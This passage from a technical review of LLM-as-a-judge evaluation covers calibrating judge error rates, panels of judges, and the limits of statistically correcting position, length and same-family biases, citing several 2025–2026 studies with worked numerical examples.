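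One reason is that ΔJ can be zero even when the error rates differ. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 on one system, and 0.80 and 0.90 on another. J is 0.70 for both. If each system is right 70 per cent of the time, their pass rates are 69 and 59 per cent, and shared calibration turns that difference into a false lead of 14 points for the first system. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately is safer. In engineering, the interval for ΔJ included zero, but Mistral Large's specificity was clearly lower on Gemma (0.637) than on Qwen (0.796). A developer who saw that difference would have had reason to distrust the 21-point lead that shared calibration gave Gemma.

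These checks are also imprecise at ordinary sample sizes. With a judge like the one in the worked example and 200 labelled outputs from each of two systems that are right 70 per cent of the time, the margin of error on ΔJ is about ±0.16, so an interval that includes zero is weak evidence that the rates are equal.

The check needs labels from both systems, so shared calibration then saves much less labeling. A developer who has those labels can use them in PPI++, which doesn't assume equal error rates. Fiedler suggests that sharing can still save work after a judge has proved stable on a particular set of models. Even then, new versions of those models could change the error rates.

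### Bounds on the error rates

A developer who only partly trusts the judge's error rates from one system can assume that its rates lie within a range. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates a system's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together by finding the values that make the observed labels and verdicts most probable. The method restricts the error rates to intervals calculated from the human labels. If the judge caught 15 of 20 labelled failures, for instance, the method would allow a catch rate between about 0.62 and 0.83.

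The restriction prevents implausible estimates when there are few labels. On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, it lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9 per cent compared with methods such as PPI++. Grouping the outputs by the judge's confidence, with separate error rates for each group, increased the reduction to as much as 30 per cent.

Shen and colleagues take their bounds from labels on the system being evaluated, so their method still needs those labels, though it gets more information from them. They leave transferring error rates between tasks to future work. They also prove that fixing the error rates at slightly wrong values causes a bias that more data can't remove. When failures are rare, the most damaging mistake is using the wrong rate for how often the judge flags good outputs.

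Bounds borrowed from other systems could at least produce a range that reflects uncertainty about the judge's error rates. Suppose past systems suggest that a judge's sensitivity is between 0.85 and 0.95 and its specificity between 0.60 and 0.80. The Rogan–Gladen formula, applied to the pass rates of A and B, then gives a true accuracy between 0.53 and 0.75 for A and between 0.65 and 0.86 for B. The ranges overlap, so the developer could not tell from the verdicts which system is better.

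Some parts of a calibration carry over to new data better than others. Kargi and Salinas took from one collection of human votes the β that converts score differences into win probabilities, and used it on two other collections. The average error of the ratings rose only from 23.0 to 23.9 Elo points on one and from 32.0 to 32.3 on the other. But the borrowed margins of error were too narrow, and the 90 per cent intervals contained the human rating only 71 and 82 per cent of the time. Recalculating the margins with human votes from the new collections raised both figures to about 94 per cent.

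### Calibrating on several systems

Labelling the outputs of several systems reveals more about how a judge's errors vary than labelling those of one. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested this on feedback that 14 language models wrote about 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The same 14 models then judged all the feedback.

The judges approved most feedback, whether or not it was valid. They recognised more than 96 per cent of valid feedback but caught less than 25 per cent of invalid feedback. Strong models were not necessarily good judges. According to *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a project page from AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback (53.5 per cent) but also approved the least valid feedback (83.8 per cent).

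The researchers modelled each judge's sensitivity and specificity using human labels for feedback from five models. They then used the judges' verdicts to estimate the quality of another model's feedback, with a largest error of 1.2 percentage points. The labelling took about 200 hours, or 40 per model, but new models require no further labelling.

This is shared calibration too, and it worked much better than it did for Fiedler. Using fourteen judges and five labelled models probably averages out some of the differences that ruin a calibration based on one judge and one model. It probably also helped that all the models did the same narrow task on the same programs. The evidence is limited, though, because people had labelled feedback from only six models, so each calibration on five left only one for testing. The calibration could still fail for a model with a very different style.

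### Panels of judges

A panel of judges can reach a verdict without human labels, but the size of its error depends on how it combines votes. In the same study, majority voting reduced the largest error only from 17.6 to 14.8 points, while rejecting feedback whenever at least four of the 14 judges objected reduced it to 2.8 points.

A majority vote among lenient judges can approve almost anything. Suppose each of the 14 judges independently objects to 25 per cent of invalid feedback and 4 per cent of valid feedback. Rejecting feedback only when a majority of at least eight object would catch just 1 per cent of the invalid feedback, which is worse than using a single judge. Rejecting it when at least four object would catch 48 per cent of the invalid feedback and lose only 0.2 per cent of the valid feedback. These figures are only illustrative, because real judges share mistakes. Choosing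 the threshold well requires knowing that the judges are lenient, and that requires some labels.

Averaging the judges' scores needs no threshold, but it leaves any bias they share. *CARE* (2026) adds that most work on removing bias considers one judge at a time, although biases can compound when several judges are combined.

### Pulling judges towards a consensus

*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a judging panel's average ratings as a training target. Ten models answered the same prompts and judged each other's answers, so each judge produced its own Elo ratings. A small neural network then learned to adjust how much each verdict changes the ratings, to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of all ten. Its inputs include how closely each answer resembles the one the judge would have written, which can reveal self-preference.

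The researchers trained the network on one set of prompts and tested it on 100 new prompts with human labels. The spread of ratings between judges fell by 63 per cent, and the judges' average correlation with the human ranking rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

The simple average of the ten judges did better still, with a correlation of 0.89. With verdicts from all ten judges already available, averaging them would therefore give a better ranking than using any one adjusted judge. The adjustment mainly improves weak judges, bringing them closer to the strong ones.

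The best evidence that agreement can mislead comes from a variant that leaves out the information about the judge's own answer. This variant made the judges agree even more closely, but their average correlation with the human ranking fell to 0.51, below the 0.65 they had before any adjustment. A developer without human labels would have seen only the improved agreement and might have chosen this version. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, their method may reinforce it.

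### Estimating quality and bias together

Latent-variable models try to separate quality from bias instead of averaging judges. They treat each system's quality as a hidden number and estimate it together with the judge's preferences. If a judge sees answer a first and answer b second, a typical model is

log-odds of choosing a = s_a − s_b + κ + c × (x_a − x_b)

Here s is quality, κ is the judge's preference for the answer shown first, and x is a feature such as length. The coefficient c measures how much the judge favours that feature. Without κ and c, this is the Bradley–Terry model. A log-odds of 0 means a 50 per cent chance, and 1 means 73 per cent.

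Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, fitted a model of this kind to GPT-4's verdicts and grades on MT-Bench. They estimated a same-family effect of 0.411, which would turn an even contest into a 60 per cent chance of winning for the model from the judge's family. The length effect was 0.163 (interval 0.058 to 0.268). The position effect was −0.165, a preference for the second answer. The paper prints its interval as −0.253 to +0.076, which would include zero, but the plus sign is probably a misprint, because an upper end of −0.076 would centre the interval on the estimate.

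The correction changed the order of about one in ten pairs of systems. Katoch and colleagues present this as recovered signal, but they did not compare the new ranking with human votes, so their real-data results show only that the ranking changed. They also report that models from the judge's provider received the largest upward corrections, which is puzzling because removing a judge's bias toward its own provider's models should lower those models' scores. In simulations, the corrected model came closer to the true ranking than simple averages did, but the researchers chose the kinds of bias the simulated judges had.

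Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, checked their results against human judgments. Their model estimates how strongly each judge responds to differences in quality. They show that if the model leaves out position, a judge with a strong position preference looks less responsive than it is, even if it sees every pair in both orders. Let D be the share of equally good pairs in which the judge chooses the first answer minus the share in which it chooses the second. For close comparisons, leaving out position multiplies the judge's apparent responsiveness by about 1 − D². A judge that chooses the first answer in 90 per cent of equally good pairs has D = 0.8, so it appears only about 36 per cent as responsive as it is. A panel that drops or downweights judges that seem unresponsive could then discard a useful one.

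Including position reduced the log loss in predicting new verdicts by 14 to 23 per cent on four datasets. On MT-Bench, the model without position ranked Claude v1 first and GPT-4 second. Including position swapped the two, and the order of all six systems then matched the human one. Adding length and family effects did not change the order. The result is encouraging but small, because only the top two systems changed places.

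### Why verdicts alone cannot separate quality from bias

Suppose a judge has no position preference and prefers a long answer to a short one 73 per cent of the time, which is a log-odds of 1. Three explanations predict the same verdicts: the long answer could be better by 1 unit, with no bias; the two answers could be equally good, with a bonus of 1 for length; or the long answer could be worse by 1 unit, with a bonus of 2.

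Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that this problem affects every comparison in such a model. For any number δ, replacing each answer's quality s by s + δx and replacing c by c − δ leaves every predicted probability unchanged, because the difference in quality between a and b rises by δ(x_a − x_b) and the effect of the feature falls by the same amount. The verdicts therefore cannot be used to choose between the two versions. They determine only the apparent quality, s + c·x.

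More data does not help determine c. Xu and colleagues checked 48 sets of verdicts from real judges, the largest with about 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest. In every set, changing c and letting the quality scores readjust did not change the fit to the data at all.

Software will still report a value for c, because such models usually include a prior, an assumption about which values are plausible before seeing the data. A common prior favours small values for both quality differences and bias. If the prior on bias is weak, the estimate is approximately

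c = covariance of apparent quality and x / variance of x

This is the slope of a straight line fitted to a plot of apparent quality against the feature. The model treats any tendency for long answers to win as bias, which is correct only if long answers are no better than short ones on average. A penalty on large coefficients, which many programs apply by default, works the same way.

The correction therefore helps on some tasks and hurts on others. Xu and colleagues built answers from true and false statements and added empty elaboration at random, so length was unrelated to quality. For five fairly cheap judges, the correction raised the share of the five best answers that the ranking found by 20 to 32 percentage points. With Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from 50 to 82 per cent. Most of the stronger judges needed no correction, and for Claude Haiku 4.5 it lowered the share from 93 to 87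 per cent. On SummEval, a set of news summaries with human scores, people rated longer summaries higher. There the correction removed score differences that reflected real quality, and the share fell from 52 to 43 per cent.

The proof concerns single answers, each with its own quality and a fixed length. When the aim is to rank systems, a model can estimate c from the variation in length among a system's answers. This requires assuming that a system's long answers are no better than its short ones, which is often doubtful.

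Family preference is harder to separate from quality, because all of a system's answers come from the same family. Liu and colleagues prove that verdicts cannot separate them if all the judges and systems come from two families. Suppose each family has one system and one judge, and both judges split their votes evenly. The systems may be equally good and the judges fair. But the votes would also split evenly if the first system were 1 unit better, its own family's judge underrated it by 1, and the other judge overrated its own family's system by 1.

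The limit also applies if all the verdicts come from one judge. If GPT-4 supplied all the data that Katoch and colleagues used, as their description suggests, the family effect of 0.411 reflects the penalty in their model as well as the verdicts.

A judge from a third family can distinguish the two explanations if it is not biased towards either of the other two families. This further assumption can fail, as it did for the OpenAI judge that favoured Anthropic's systems in Han and Kim's study.

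### What comparisons can still reveal

Position bias is different because a developer can change the order without changing the answers. Suppose a judge's log-odds of choosing A are 1 when A comes first, and its log-odds of choosing B are 0 when B comes first. If d is A's apparent advantage and κ is the effect of coming first, then d + κ = 1 and −d + κ = 0, so both d and κ are 0.5. Swapping the answers reverses the sign of d but not κ, which makes it possible to separate them. The position correction in *OSCAR* therefore rests on firmer evidence than a correction for family.

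The same idea can make length bias measurable. Xu and colleagues wrote a short and a long version of each answer with the same content, and required the model to assign both versions the same quality. Any preference between the two must then come from length or position. Verdicts on 40 such pairs gave strong evidence about c, whereas the same number of comparisons had given none before. The method works only if the added words do not change the answer's quality. It also requires control over how the answers are written, which a developer ranking finished systems may not have.

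A few trusted labels can show whether a correction is safe to use. Xu and colleagues propose applying a correction only if it agrees with a small set of trusted comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected model does. They tested this check 6,000 times for each number of comparisons, across 60 sets of answers. With 10 or more trusted comparisons, the correction never passed when length was a real sign of quality, though with only 60 sets the true failure rate could be as high as 6 per cent. Even when length was irrelevant to quality, the correction passed only 34 per cent of the time with 10 comparisons and 59 per cent with 40. The check covers only the features in the model, so a preference for one system's answers that those features don't capture would remain in the ranking.
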